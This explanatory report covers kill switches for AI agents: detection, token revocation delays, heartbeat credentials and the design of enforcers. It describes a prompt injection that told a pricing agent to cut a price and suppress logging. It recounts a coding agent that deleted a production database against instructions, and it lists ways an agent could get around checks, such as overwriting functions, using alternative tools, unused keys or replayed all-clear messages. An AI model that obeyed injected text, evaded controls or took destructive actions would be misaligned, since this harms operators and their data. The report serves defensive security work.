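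Nenshad Bardoliwalla, who leads product management for ServiceNow's AI products, presented a pricing agent under a prompt-injection attack that instructed it to set the shipping price to $1 and not log the change. AI Control Tower, ServiceNow's product for managing AI agents, detected the instructions and used Veza's data to identify the systems at risk. Bardoliwalla said the product could either fix the problem autonomously or leave a person in control. He chose the second option and activated the kill switch, which disabled the agent's access to models and tools through ServiceNow's AI Gateway. TechTarget reports that the workflow also generated a security incident and audit documentation.

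The instruction not to log anything is a good test of a company's telemetry. If the only record of a price change is a note that the agent writes with a logging tool, an attacker can suppress it with one sentence. If the gateway or pricing database logs the change itself, the record doesn't depend on the agent. A fixed minimum price would also have stopped this attack, without anyone having to interpret the instruction.

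A week later, ServiceNow's president, Amit Zavery, presented the same attack on stage as a simulated alert. *Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Zavery pressed one button, and the system revoked the agent's permissions, traced its actions across every system it had touched and opened a top-priority incident. The reports differ on what the switch cut off. Blocking an agent at a gateway leaves its accounts valid, while revoking its permissions can also stop requests that bypass the gateway. The two demonstrations may have been different, or the product may do both.

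Accounts also differ on what detected the attack. TechTarget says Veza's access graph raised the alert, while the newsletter credits AI Control Tower. TechTarget's version seems unlikely, since a map of permissions can't recognise a malicious instruction. Techzine notes that ServiceNow also acts on detections from other companies' tools, and the demonstration included tools from Cisco and Fortinet.

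Neither event included an error rate. Each used an attack ServiceNow had prepared, so the audience learned that the steps could work together once an alert existed. Techzine found the technical parts impressive but thought ServiceNow promised more than it could demonstrably deliver.

The planned link between Armis's network monitoring and Veza's permissions was only a preview at the April briefing. It would also use Traceloop's tools, and would fully combine permissions, reachability and telemetry. ServiceNow demonstrated a narrower working workflow, with an alert about one agent and a view of what its permissions put at risk.

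### What has shipped since August

Customers can now use the kill switch. ServiceNow's *AI Control Tower release notes* (2025, with additions through August 2026) list support for ServiceNow's own agents and two Amazon platforms, and limited support for Google's Vertex AI. Operators can also revoke an agent's session tokens through Okta. The same update added connections that collect traces from Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

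In September, ServiceNow added policies that respond automatically to detected threats and a log that distinguishes manual from automated containments, according to its *AI Control Tower release notes* (2026). The release also extended the kill switch to agents on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and let operators retry a containment that had failed or only partly worked. In its app store, ServiceNow says each policy watches for one type of threat and contains the agent when that threat crosses a threshold the customer sets. The company calls this an "MVP release" (minimum viable product), meaning a first version with only the essential features.

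The September notes list Veza among the connected enforcement points but do not mention Armis, so it is unclear whether customers can use the previewed three-way join.

The October update, Patch 1, weakens detection by default. It turns off model-based screening for prompt injection, deviation from the agent's goal and leaks of the system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions. ServiceNow had turned on leak detection by default in August. Patch 1 also turns off the AI agent that rates the severity of security events, and it sets the default sampling rate to 1 per cent. ServiceNow says it made these changes to reduce token consumption, the amount of text its models process. Customers who upgrade keep their existing choice of which detections are on.

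These detections examine activity after it happens, and ServiceNow calls them "post-runtime". The product has separate guardrails that act on prompt injection and data leakage in real time. But an automatic policy that depends on a post-runtime detection can't trigger until the customer turns that detection on.

APMdigest's *ServiceNow Expands AI Control Tower* repeats ServiceNow's claim from May that AI Control Tower can detect an agent exceeding its permissions and shut it down "in real time". In Patch 1, the setting that supplies permission data on access issues and privileged agents is off by default. The update also removes the built-in connection to Traceloop, so customers who use it to monitor agents outside ServiceNow have to create a new connection after upgrading.

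### Which vendors publish a decision rule

ServiceNow publishes one complete rule, but for a different feature also called a kill switch. *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) concerns agents that start repeatedly on the same record and run up charges. By default, a record counts as a problem when it triggers the same agent five times in 24 hours. A day counts as a breach when 25 records reach that level, and the rule is met after three consecutive breach days.

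A scheduled job checks the figures once a day. By default, it only sends warning emails. If the customer selects enforcement, the job also disables the trigger on the third day, by which time the agent has started at least $5\times25\times3=375$ times. That delay is tolerable for cost control but far too long to stop a data theft. However, customers can test the rule and change its numbers if they disagree with them.

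Two other vendors, Okta and MuleSoft, leave the decision to a person. Okta says that an administrator has to activate its kill switch by hand, and that policy violations, anomalous behaviour and runtime signals do not trigger it. MuleSoft flags agents automatically but quarantines them only after human review. ServiceNow's threat-response policies can run automatically, but the customer has to set the threshold. None of these vendors appears to publish a rule that combines permissions, reachability and telemetry into a decision to stop an agent.

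### Why false alarms dominate

Harmful calls are rare, which makes even a very accurate detector frustrating to use. Suppose a hypothetical company's agents make a million calls a day, ten of them harmful. Its detector catches 99 per cent of the harmful calls and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones.

| | Calls a day | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 99% | 9.9 |
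| Harmless | 999,990 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |

The detector raises about 1,010 alarms a day, and about 10 of them are real. The probability that any given alarm is real is therefore

$$\frac{9.9}{9.9+1000}\approx 0.0098,$$

or slightly under 1 per cent. The detector makes few mistakes per call, but harmless calls outnumber harmful ones by roughly 100,000 to one. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000.

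Reviewing the day's alarms at five minutes each would take 84 hours, more than ten people can work in a full day. If the software instead stops an agent at every alarm, and the company has 500 agents, each one is wrongly stopped twice a day on average. Automatic stopping makes sense only if preventing one harmful call is worth more than about 100 needless interruptions, which could be true for an agent that moves money but seems unlikely for one that updates postal addresses.

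Grouping alarms reduces the reviewer's work. By default, MuleSoft waits an hour before it repeats an alert for the same agent, type of anomaly and verdict, so a badly written prompt that causes hundreds of false alarms produces far fewer alerts. But a real attack of the same type within that hour may raise no new alert.

A second check can help more if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it confirms 95 per cent of the true alarms and 1 per cent of the false ones. About 9 true alarms and 10 false ones would remain, which a small team could handle. But two models that read the same misleading text may well make the same mistake, and then the second check would remove far fewer false alarms than in this example.

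The map of permissions and reachable systems narrows the search. Say 5 per cent of the calls come from agents whose blast radius includes critical systems, and eight of the ten harmful calls are among them. The same detector, applied only to those 50,000 calls, produces about 50 false alarms and 8 true ones, so roughly one alarm in seven is real. The other two harmful calls get less attention, as does any agent wrongly placed in the low-risk group, perhaps because nobody recorded a key it could read.

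Sampling also shortens the queue, but it leaves most of the activity unchecked. If the company checked a random 1 per cent of its million calls, it would get about ten false alarms a day. The chance of checking at least one of the ten harmful calls would be $1-0.99^{10}$, or just under 10 per cent, so a kill switch triggered by the sample would miss all ten on about nine days out of ten. A sample of that size can still help estimate how common a problem is over several months.

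## How is access revoked, and how quickly does it take effect?

After someone decides to stop an agent, the systems it calls have to start refusing its requests. How soon they start depends mostly on how they check its access token. A system has to check some tokens with the server that issued them. It can check others by itself, but then it may not learn that an operator revoked one a minute ago.

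### Self-contained and opaque tokens

A self-contained token carries all the information the receiving system needs, including who the agent is, what it may do and when the token expires. The authorization server signs this information with a private key. The receiving system checks the signature with the matching public key, which it can store in advance, and compares the expiry time with its own clock. The check is fast and works even when the authorization server is down.

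That independence makes these tokens hard to revoke. Suppose the pricing agent gets a one-hour token at 9:00 and an operator revokes it at 9:20. The signature is still correct and the expiry time is still 10:00, so a system that checks only those two things will accept the agent's calls for another 40 minutes. *Provable Authority* (2026), which proposes a protocol for checking who authorised a transaction, explains that a signature and an expiry time cannot show whether anyone has revoked a credential since it was issued. To find that out, the receiving system needs a live status check or a sufficiently recent signed status record.

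An opaque token is a random string that means nothing to the receiving system, so the system sends it to the issuer, which looks it up and replies that it is active or inactive. A revocation can therefore take effect on the agent's next call. However, this check requires an extra exchange with the issuer. If the issuer doesn't answer, the receiving system must either fail closed, which stops agents that are working properly, or accept tokens it can't check.

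Most tokens of both kinds are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. *AI Identity* describes tokens bound to a private key, where each request needs a new signature covering details such as the address and the time. A thief who copies only the token can't use it. But this binding doesn't help an operator stop the agent, because the agent's software has the key.

### The OAuth standards

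Many access tokens on the web use OAuth 2.0, a set of standards published by the Internet Engineering Task Force. RFC 7009 covers revoking tokens, and RFC 7662 covers checking them with the issuer, which is called introspection.

Under the revocation standard, the program that holds a token sends it to the authorization server and asks the server to invalidate it, for instance when a user logs out. The server checks that it issued the token to that program and rejects requests from anyone else, so this method doesn't suit an operator who wants to cut off an uncooperative agent. Operators generally use the login service's administration tools instead, and those differ between vendors.

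Many agents also have a refresh token, which they exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. The standard requires servers that implement it to support revoking refresh tokens, but only recommends the same for access tokens. If an operator revokes just the refresh token, the agent can't renew its access, but it can keep using a self-contained access token until the token expires.

With introspection, the receiving system sends the token to the issuer and gets back a short record with an "active" field that shows whether the token is still valid. It can do this for self-contained tokens too, if configured to. Receiving systems often store the answer to save time. If they store it for 60 seconds, a revoked token can keep working for up to a minute.

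That storage time can vary by action. *Provable Authority* gives each piece of evidence its own maximum age, which depends partly on the risk of the transaction. For example, a company could accept a minute-old answer when an agent reads a price but require a live one when the agent makes a payment.

Issuers can also distribute lists of revoked tokens. IETF's *ACAP* (2026), a draft proposal, keeps a record of revoked tokens that overrides their expiry times, but the receiving systems still have to see that record. *Federated Computing as Code (FCaC)* (2026) notes that ending a valid credential early requires sending additional evidence to the systems that check credentials, which must then store it. A system that fetches the list every ten minutes can be up to ten minutes out of date.

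A more drastic option is to replace the issuer's signing key. Once the receiving systems stop trusting the old key, every token signed with it fails, including those of agents that have done nothing wrong. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a more selective arrangement, in which an operator can revoke a single token, all of an agent's tokens, all tokens for a task or all tokens in a chain of delegation. To stop one agent, the operator would normally revoke all of its tokens, since it may hold several.

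### Telling other services about a change

The OpenID Foundation, an industry standards body, developed the Shared Signals Framework so that services can send each other notice of revocations. One service sends signed messages about security changes to others that have subscribed. A companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines messages for particular changes, such as a revoked session or a changed credential.

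Suppose a login service ends the pricing agent's session. The login service sends a message to the order system, which checks the message's signature, finds the session and closes it. The order system doesn't have to check the agent's status on every call. The message can arrive within moments if the login service pushes it, but a system that collects messages every minute may receive it a minute late.

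The standards make fast revocation possible but do not guarantee it, because the receiving service still has to act on the message. A service that never subscribed will not receive the message, and one that receives it may not recognise the agent's identifier or may leave existing connections open.

Okta and 11 other companies, including Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike and ServiceNow, formed the Blueprint Alliance in September 2026 to develop a shared design for securing agents. According to SC Media's *Okta*, all members have committed to make their products work together through existing standards, including the Shared Signals Framework and CAEP. Okta's *Industry Leaders Form the Blueprint Alliance to Advance a Shared Architecture* (2026) lists "instant and reversible" containment among the group's principles. The announcement presents this as an aim, and customers will need to see delays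 measured in working products to judge whether the group has met it.

### Short-lived tokens

An operator can revoke access without sending revocation messages by giving tokens short lifetimes and refusing to renew them. If a token lasts for time $L$ and the operator stops renewals at a random moment, the token stays valid for another $L/2$ on average. In the worst case, when the agent has just renewed it, the token stays valid for $L$.

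The Cloud Security Alliance describes task tokens that last five minutes by default. An agent on a longer task renews its token before it expires, with the same permissions or fewer, and a limit on renewals stops the agent from extending its access indefinitely. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) puts the usual lifetime of OAuth access tokens at 15 to 60 minutes.

Short token lifetimes make agents depend more on the issuer. With five-minute tokens, 500 agents need about 6,000 renewals an hour, compared with 500 for one-hour tokens. That is a small load for a modern server, but a ten-minute issuer outage would stop all 500 agents, while most agents with one-hour tokens would keep working.

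### Credentials that lapse without a heartbeat

Deochake, who works at the security company SentinelOne, proposes credentials that stop working unless a parent agent keeps renewing them. A parent agent creates sub-agents and gives them work. With his recommended settings, the scheme works as follows.

1. Every ten seconds, the parent signs a short message called a heartbeat, which contains the number of the current ten-second period.
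2. A sub-agent that wants to use a system signs the latest heartbeat together with a random number from that system. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old request.
3. The system compares the heartbeat's number with the current period according to its own clock. If the heartbeat is more than three periods old, the system refuses.
4. Otherwise, the system checks both signatures and confirms that the sub-agent's credential belongs to this parent.

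The receiving system needs only a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key. When an operator stops the parent, the heartbeats stop too, and the sub-agents soon lose access without anyone having to contact them or the systems they use.

The maximum delay is

$$W \le W_{max}+\Delta h+\epsilon$$

where $W_{max}$ is the permitted age of a heartbeat (30 seconds), $\Delta h$ is the interval between heartbeats (10 seconds) and $\epsilon$ is the difference between the two clocks. The interval appears in the sum because the system counts whole periods. A heartbeat from the start of one period stays valid for the rest of that period and the next three, or 40 seconds in all. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds.

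He calls this a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, which is correct for a one-hour token that nobody can revoke. Compared with a five-minute certificate, it is a 7.5-fold improvement. A receiving system that checks every call with the issuer should cut off an agent faster than a heartbeat does, as long as the network works. The main advantage of heartbeats is that they still work when the network fails.

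Deochake also tested the scheme with five agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. After he stopped their parent, agents with ordinary tokens made 175 more calls in 44.7 seconds, and their tokens would have worked for almost another hour. Agents with heartbeat credentials made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. Both groups made about four calls a second, so the difference came from the shorter window. A chart in the paper shows zero calls after revocation with heartbeats, which is true only once the window has closed.

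The scheme has several weaknesses, some of which Deochake discusses. If a receiving system's clock runs 30 seconds slow, the window grows from 40 to 70 seconds. If someone steals the parent's signing key, they can keep producing heartbeats until the receiving systems get a message to stop trusting the key. Lost heartbeats can also stop healthy agents, although in his simulation the systems refused only 0.15 per cent of legitimate requests when 10 per cent of heartbeats were lost.

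Stopping one sub-agent is less certain than stopping all of them. Deochake suggests that the parent leave the unwanted sub-agent out when it distributes heartbeats. But his algorithm produces the same heartbeat for all of a parent's sub-agents, so the excluded one could probably keep working if another sub-agent passed it a copy. In one of the distribution methods he supports, agents forward heartbeats to each other.

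Every receiving system also has to support the extra check. In his OAuth version, Deochake suggests tokens that last up to 24 hours, because the heartbeats limit their use in practice. A system that ignored the heartbeat fields would accept such a token for the full day. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes the scheme as an efficient way to cut off a line of agents, but only when its assumptions about heartbeats and clocks hold.

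*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to supercomputers. Each machine regularly reports its condition to a group of coordinators. If the report shows no problems, they grant the machine a lease, which is permission to operate for a limited time. The machine counts the lease from the moment it sent the report, so a slow reply shortens the lease. It uses a clock that only moves forward, which avoids having to synchronise clocks between machines. But because the machine calculates its own deadline, the agent must not be able to alter the software that does this.

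### Okta's kill switch

In March 2026, Okta said it could "instantly revoke all access tokens" if an agent did something unexpected. A support article online in June described a slower procedure, in which an administrator had to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the associated authorization server. Once all three were disabled, the agent could get no new tokens, but Okta said its existing tokens remained valid until they expired unless an administrator explicitly revoked them.

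An administrator who followed only those three steps could therefore believe the agent had stopped while it was still making calls. The third step, disabling the authorization server, would also prevent any other agents that rely on it for tokens from renewing their access.

The article advised customers who needed a near-real-time response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for responding manually. An undated Okta blog post describes the switch as generally available and says it cuts off access "in a single action". The post may describe a later version, but it doesn't mention what happens to existing tokens. Okta includes the kill switch in its Okta for AI Agents product but not in the cheaper, basic Agent SSO service.

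At its September conference, Okta announced a broader switch. SC Media's *Okta enhances AI agent security with new platform features and Blueprint Alliance* reports that the "planned" version will revoke active tokens and end sessions when an administrator deactivates an agent. That would close the gap in the support article. SC Media gives no release date, and as of early October 2026 it is unclear whether customers can use the new version. Okta had earlier promised a separate feature that revokes unapproved permissions in real time, with early access planned by the fourth quarter, but that announcement did not mention the kill switch (Okta, 2026).

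Even the new version can't make every receiving system refuse a token. If the order system checks only signatures and expiry times, it will accept a self-contained token that Okta has revoked. Instead of relying on the word "instantly", a customer can measure the delay by getting a token for a harmless agent, deactivating the agent, and timing how long each connected system keeps accepting the token.

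### Adding up the delay

The total delay has four parts:

$$D=t_{detection}+t_{decision}+t_{propagation}+t_{validity}$$

The delay between an agent's first harmful call and the end of its access has four parts. Detection lasts from that call until the alarm, and decision is the time a person or software then takes to decide to revoke access. Propagation is the time the revocation takes to reach the systems that must enforce it, and remaining validity is how long those systems continue to accept the agent's credential after that. If the four parts add up to $D$ seconds, an agent that makes $r$ calls a second can make about $r \times D$ calls before its access ends.

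Suppose the pricing agent makes two calls a second. Software detects a problem in 5 seconds, a person takes 120 seconds to approve the stop, and the agent's self-contained token still has 30 minutes left at that point. No message goes to the receiving systems, so propagation adds no delay. The total delay is $5+120+1,800=1,925$ seconds, long enough for 3,850 calls. If software revokes access automatically and every receiving system refuses the agent within 6 seconds of the first harmful call, only 12 calls get through.

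The table separates the effects of the two things that changed between those examples. It assumes that a revocation takes one second to reach the issuer's records when receiving systems check with the issuer live.

| How receiving systems check access | Who decides | Detection | Decision | Propagation | Remaining validity | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained token, 30 minutes left | Person | 5 s | 120 s | 0 s | 1,800 s | 3,850 |
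| Self-contained token, 30 minutes left | Software | 5 s | 0 s | 0 s | 1,800 s | 3,610 |
| Five-minute token, just renewed | Person | 5 s | 120 s | 0 s | 300 s | 850 |
| Heartbeat, 40-second maximum | Person | 5 s | 120 s | 0 s | 40 s | 330 |
| Live check with the issuer | Person | 5 s | 120 s | 1 s | 0 s | 252 |
| Live check with the issuer | Software | 5 s | 0 s | 1 s | 0 s | 12 |

While the old token still works, automating the decision prevents only 240 of the 3,850 calls. Changing how systems check the token prevents nearly 3,600, even if a person still makes the decision. After that change, almost all the remaining delay is the two minutes the person takes to decide, and whether to automate that decision is a separate policy question.

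The rate of two calls a second is invented but not wildly high, since each agent in Deochake's test made about 0.8 calls a second. Detection in five seconds is probably optimistic for many products. If detection took ten minutes, even an automatic switch with a live check would let through about 1,200 calls.

Revocation can't take effect instantly when a message has to cross a network. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) simulated the compromise of a payment agent in a chain of three, with a network delay of ten time steps. Even the fastest revocation method it tested allowed an average of 14.9 unauthorised operations. That is close to the 15 expected if each of the three agents acted on half of the steps, which supports estimating the damage by multiplying the agents' rate of operations by the delay.

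The formula also holds only if the operator has revoked the right credential. A static API key may have no expiry date, so it stays valid until someone cancels it. Delegated or queued work can continue after the agent's token stops working.

### The nine-second database deletion

These numbers can be compared with the speed of the PocketOS deletion, in which a coding agent reportedly wiped the production database and its backups with a single call to Railway, the company's infrastructure provider. "It took 9 seconds," the founder, Jer Crane, wrote the next day in an X post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

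Railway's account confirms the central facts but doesn't give a duration. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, adds that the token the agent found was long-lived and covered everything in the user's account. Railway's software accepted the request as it would one from an ordinary script and carried out the deletion immediately.

Railway disagrees with Crane about the backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion made them look unavailable in the user interface, and that Railway also keeps separate disaster backups at another site. The company recovered the database, which took about an hour according to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses*. The loss first described as permanent was therefore temporary, although the deletion command itself provided no way to recover the data.

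Nine seconds is much shorter than the 125 seconds the invented company needs for detection and approval, so a person approving the stop would have been too late. Whether an automatic switch with a six-second delay would have been fast enough depends on when the nine seconds began. If they began when the agent found the token, software might have raised an alarm and revoked the token before the agent used it. If they cover only the deletion call, the agent had already sent the command by the time the software had a harmful call to detect.

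The agent needed only one call, which matters more than how fast the agent acted. Even if it had waited an hour to make that call, a switch that reacted only to harmful calls would have been too late.

### Harms that need a check beforehand

Suppose an agent needs $k$ calls to cause a particular harm. If software can detect the problem from the first call, revocation can prevent the full harm only when $k$ is greater than $r \times D$. That means more than 12 calls in the automatic example, and more than 3,850 with the self-contained token and human approval.

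Suppose the pricing agent copies 40,000 customer records, one per call. At two calls a second, this would take more than five and a half hours, so even the slow switch would protect about 90 per cent of the records. But if the database returns all 40,000 in one call, even the fastest switch would protect none. Limiting how many records a single call can return would therefore give the operator time to use the switch.

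Making an action reversible also gives the operator more time. Before the PocketOS case, Railway let customers undo a deletion for 48 hours if they made it through the dashboard, but not if they made it through the API, the interface that programs use. The company knew this. In a support thread called *Postgress volume lost*, an employee told another customer that a deletion through the API on 13 April, 11 days before the agent deleted PocketOS's database, was immediate and permanent. On 1 May, Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that deletions through the API would also be reversible for 48 hours. An operator who needs 32 minutes to stop an agent now has plenty of time to restore the data afterwards.

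Some actions can't be undone. If an agent sends customer records to a stranger, the company can't take back what the stranger has seen, and a payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recover. When a single call can cause this kind of harm, only a check before the action can prevent it. This was also true of deleting a volume through Railway's API until Railway added a 48-hour delay.

That check doesn't have to involve a person. Abdelwahab says Railway already offered tokens that work only in one project or environment. If the agent had found a token limited to the staging environment, Railway should have refused to delete the production volume, the storage unit that held the database. A gateway can also check each request before it reaches the receiving system. SecureWorld points out that the agent did what a written instruction prohibited. A refusal by Railway's software would not have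 depended on the agent following instructions.

When software can't tell whether an action is acceptable, a person can review it before it runs. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes human approval for individual actions, with a record that links each action to the credential and the person who authorised it. If each approval takes two minutes, as it does at the invented company, a person couldn't approve every call from an agent that makes two calls a second. The company could require approval only for payments, large data exports and permanent deletions, and let the agent read prices without approval.

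## What must be kept separate: the agent, the observer and the enforcer?

A check before an action prevents harm only if the agent can't skip, alter or go around it. Suppose the invented company's developers write the check as a function inside the pricing agent's own program. If the agent can run code, a malicious instruction in a document could lead it to replace that function in the running program with one that always approves, even though the source code would still contain the original check.

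The operator has to keep the enforcer, the component that blocks actions, out of the agent's control. The observer, which collects telemetry and raises alarms, should be separate from the enforcer because the observer is usually a much larger program and reads text that attackers may have written. The operator also needs evidence from outside the console that the agent has stopped, since the console may show only that someone issued the stop command.

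Components are separate in this sense if they are under separate control, wherever they run. Engineers use the term "trust domain" for a set of components in which whoever controls one can control the rest. Two programs on different continents share a trust domain if one administrator's password gives access to both.

### The reference monitor

These ideas are half a century older than today's agents. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of those people wrote their own programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, considered a malicious user who writes a program that modifies the operating system and bypasses its controls. Defences at the time mostly kept outsiders out, but this user, much like an AI agent that runs code, already had access and could use the computer itself to carry out the attack.

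Anderson proposed a reference monitor. Each time a running program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks whether the program's user is allowed to do so. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, it must always run, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test whether it is correct. The size condition came from experience with operating systems, which had grown to more than 100,000 instructions. Much of that code ran with unrestricted access to memory, and Anderson thought it virtually impossible to validate.

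The same conditions apply to a gateway that serves as a kill switch. If the agent can alter the gateway, it can take itself off the block list. If some of its calls bypass the gateway, those calls won't be blocked. And if the gateway is too complicated to verify, the operator can't tell whether it has either flaw. Anderson also wanted the monitor to check the operating system. Today, that would mean checking the harness and the maintenance scripts too, since the agent could bypass the gateway by starting an exempt script.

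In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles, which they described as warnings rather than absolute rules. One of them, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They were wary of storing the result of a check to save time, because every stored result must be updated when the permission changes. The order system that stores a token's validity for 60 seconds is a modern example.

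They also described the basic dilemma of a kill switch. If a file's owner revokes someone's access while that person is using the file, letting them finish may be unacceptable, because the owner may have just realised that it is sensitive. But cutting them off at once may badly disrupt their work.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Even a perfect reference monitor can't enforce every rule. In 2000 Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a rule. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that a program breaks at a definite point and can't repair afterwards. If $G$ is the set of acceptable sequences of actions, every unacceptable sequence $\sigma$ must satisfy

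$$\sigma \notin G \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \tau:\; \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin G$$

where $\sigma[..i]$ is the first $i$ actions and $\tau$ is any continuation. In words, some finite beginning of the sequence is already beyond rescue, so the monitor can act at that point without predicting the future.

Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor starts in a state that allows sending, then moves to another when the program first reads a file and refuses every message from then on. Similarly, a kill switch's enforcer applies the agent's ordinary permissions until a stop command arrives, then refuses every call. "No calls after a stop" is a safety property because one such call permanently violates it.

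Many rules that companies want to enforce are not safety properties. For example, whether the pricing agent used customer data to choose a price depends partly on what it would have done with different data, which no monitor can observe in a single run. The operator could forbid all price changes after the agent reads customer data, but this would also block harmless changes. Schneider points out that blocking more actions never breaks a safety property, so a switch that blocked every action would satisfy every such rule but prevent the agents from doing any work.

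*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. In one of its examples, a monitor that controls logins can block them for a set time after a failure. It can't enforce a rule that the system must answer each request within a set time, because it can't stop time from passing or produce the answer itself.

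The gateway can prevent calls that the pricing agent makes through it, but if a call takes a route that only a network sensor watches, the sensor can at best observe it. A rule that the agent's process must end within ten seconds resembles the deadline in the example. The gateway can refuse further calls, but something else has to end the process, and the operator has to check that the process has ended.

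### No way round the enforcer

Every consequential action has to pass through the enforcer, including actions the agent takes through scripts, sub-agents and alternative tools. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) cites a case that Galileo described when it launched its Agent Control software, in which an agent in production got past a check on its output by carrying out the same action through a different tool.

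The agent also must not hold a credential that works without the enforcer. For example, the pricing agent could use the forgotten key to connect directly to the customer database, even after an operator had blocked the agent at the gateway. The company can prevent this by configuring the database to accept connections only from the gateway.

The agent must also be unable to alter the enforcer. Dobrin and Chmiel list several easy ways to disable a control that runs in the agent's own process. In Python, for example, code can swap one loaded module for another or overwrite a function while the program is running. Moving the control to a separate process blocks those methods, but an agent with administrator rights could still edit the control's settings or restart it with a different policy, so the operator has to remove those rights as well.

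### Observers may stop an agent but not give it access

An attacker can try to mislead an observer that uses a language model, such as AgentSight. If the observer could also grant permissions, the attacker might trick it into giving the pricing agent more access by falsely claiming that the agent had passed a security review and needed it. If the observer can only ask the enforcer to remove access, the worst it can do is stop agents that are working properly. That could be expensive, but the company would notice soon and could restore their access.

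Restoring access should therefore require a different credential from removing it. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend mechanisms that need two keys, held by different people or programs, so that no single deception or breach of trust is enough to unlock them. An observer's key could stop the pricing agent, but restarting it would require an administrator's key.

The enforcer must also authenticate the signals it receives. If it accepts unsigned messages, anyone on the network can shut down the company's agents with a stop message, and a stopped agent can release itself with an all-clear. Signatures alone aren't enough, because an attacker could record a genuine all-clear and resend it later. Each message therefore also needs the agent's identifier, an expiry time and a number that works only once. Dobrin and Chmiel's authorisation tokens include an expiry time and a single-use number for the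 same reason.

NIST's zero-trust model sends messages between the decision point and the enforcement point over a control channel separate from application traffic. Without this separation, an agent that floods the network with requests might delay the command to stop it.

### What the enforcer does when it hears nothing

At some point, the enforcer will request a decision and get no response. It can then refuse the action (fail closed) or allow it (fail open). If it fails open, an attacker can simply overload the decision point and act while it can't respond.

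Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults is that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. A mistake then usually locks out somebody who should have access, and that person complains. If a system instead permits access unless a rule forbids it, a mistake usually lets in somebody who should not have access, and this may go unnoticed for a long time.

Deciding what to do when an observer stops reporting is harder. If the pricing agent's telemetry stops, the agent may be idle, the sensor may have broken, or someone may have disabled it. Regular "nothing to report" messages at least distinguish an idle agent from a broken sensor. If those stop too, the company can halt every agent, which makes its telemetry as critical as its databases, or let the agents run unobserved. One compromise is to vary the rule by action, so that without recent telemetry the pricing agent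 could still read prices but not change them.

### Evidence that the agent has stopped

Sending a stop command doesn't prove that the agent stopped. Okta's three-step procedure, for example, could leave an agent's tokens working. The systems the agent was using provide better evidence. If the order system's log shows successful requests until 9:20 and refusals after that, the block works on that system. If the log shows no requests after 9:20, the agent may be between tasks, or it may be using another account. The operator can resolve part of this uncertainty by sending each system a harmless request with the agent's token and checking that the system refuses it.

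The blog post *You Have to Be in the Execution Path*, from The Unattested Agent, argues that enforcement and evidence collection belong in the same place. A component in the path of every call receives each request before it runs and each response before it reaches the agent, and it can keep a record that the agent can't influence.

A gateway can't record a call that went around it, and a faulty gateway may record a refusal and still let the call through. The operator can find both problems by comparing the gateway's log with the receiving system's. The two logs need different administrators because a clever attacker can undo records of tampering stored inside a system, as Saltzer and Schroeder warned. Certificates that an agent's authority has ended would also need to come from a separate source, so that neither the agent nor its enforcer can forge them.

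### The Unfireable Safety Kernel

Dobrin and Chmiel work at ARYA Labs, which has published the code of its Unfireable Safety Kernel. The kernel is a separate program that approves or refuses an agent's actions. Requests go through four checkpoints, any of which can refuse them on its own.

1. The web server asks for approval before it forwards a request, which catches traffic that would otherwise skip the application's own checks.
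2. Software in the application checks each request before it reaches the code that handles it.
3. A further check takes place at the point where the program calls an individual tool.
4. The client library, which contacts the kernel, refuses actions by itself once the kernel has been unreachable or returning errors.

The agent refuses to start if it can't reach the kernel, and it halts consequential actions if it loses contact for longer than a set time. If an attacker shuts down the kernel, the agent should therefore shut down too. The kernel signs a log entry for every action it allows. The operator signs the chain of entries with a key that the kernel doesn't hold, so an attacker who takes over the kernel can't forge a valid history.

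For its main test, ARYA Labs copied its own production system, a world model that proposes and applies changes to its own components. The company gave the copy the goal of escaping and let it try 1,000 changes. The kernel refused all 704 that targeted safety-critical components and allowed the 296 harmless ones. With the kill switch on, it refused 300 more changes, including 91 harmless ones, as a complete stop should. In a separate campaign, none of the 6,240 authorisation requests, which included forged instructions and replayed approvals, resulted in a bypass.

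These results are encouraging, but they cover only attacks that the developers thought of. The company has not yet had outsiders attack a live installation. The tests assumed that the adversary could not read the operator's signing key or change the settings of the program that manages policy. ARYA Labs checked the kernel's decisions but did not confirm that the approved changes persisted. The tested system was a deterministic world model, which may behave quite differently from a language model with tools.

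Although the paper emphasizes its proof about the production code, the proof covers only one function, which decides whether the client library may contact the kernel after a failure. The function takes one of three states and two yes-or-no facts, so it has only twelve possible inputs, and an ordinary test in the same project covers them all. The function runs on the caller's side, so the proof is of little use if the agent has replaced the client library. Dobrin and Chmiel tested the code that handles signatures and policies but did not prove it correct.

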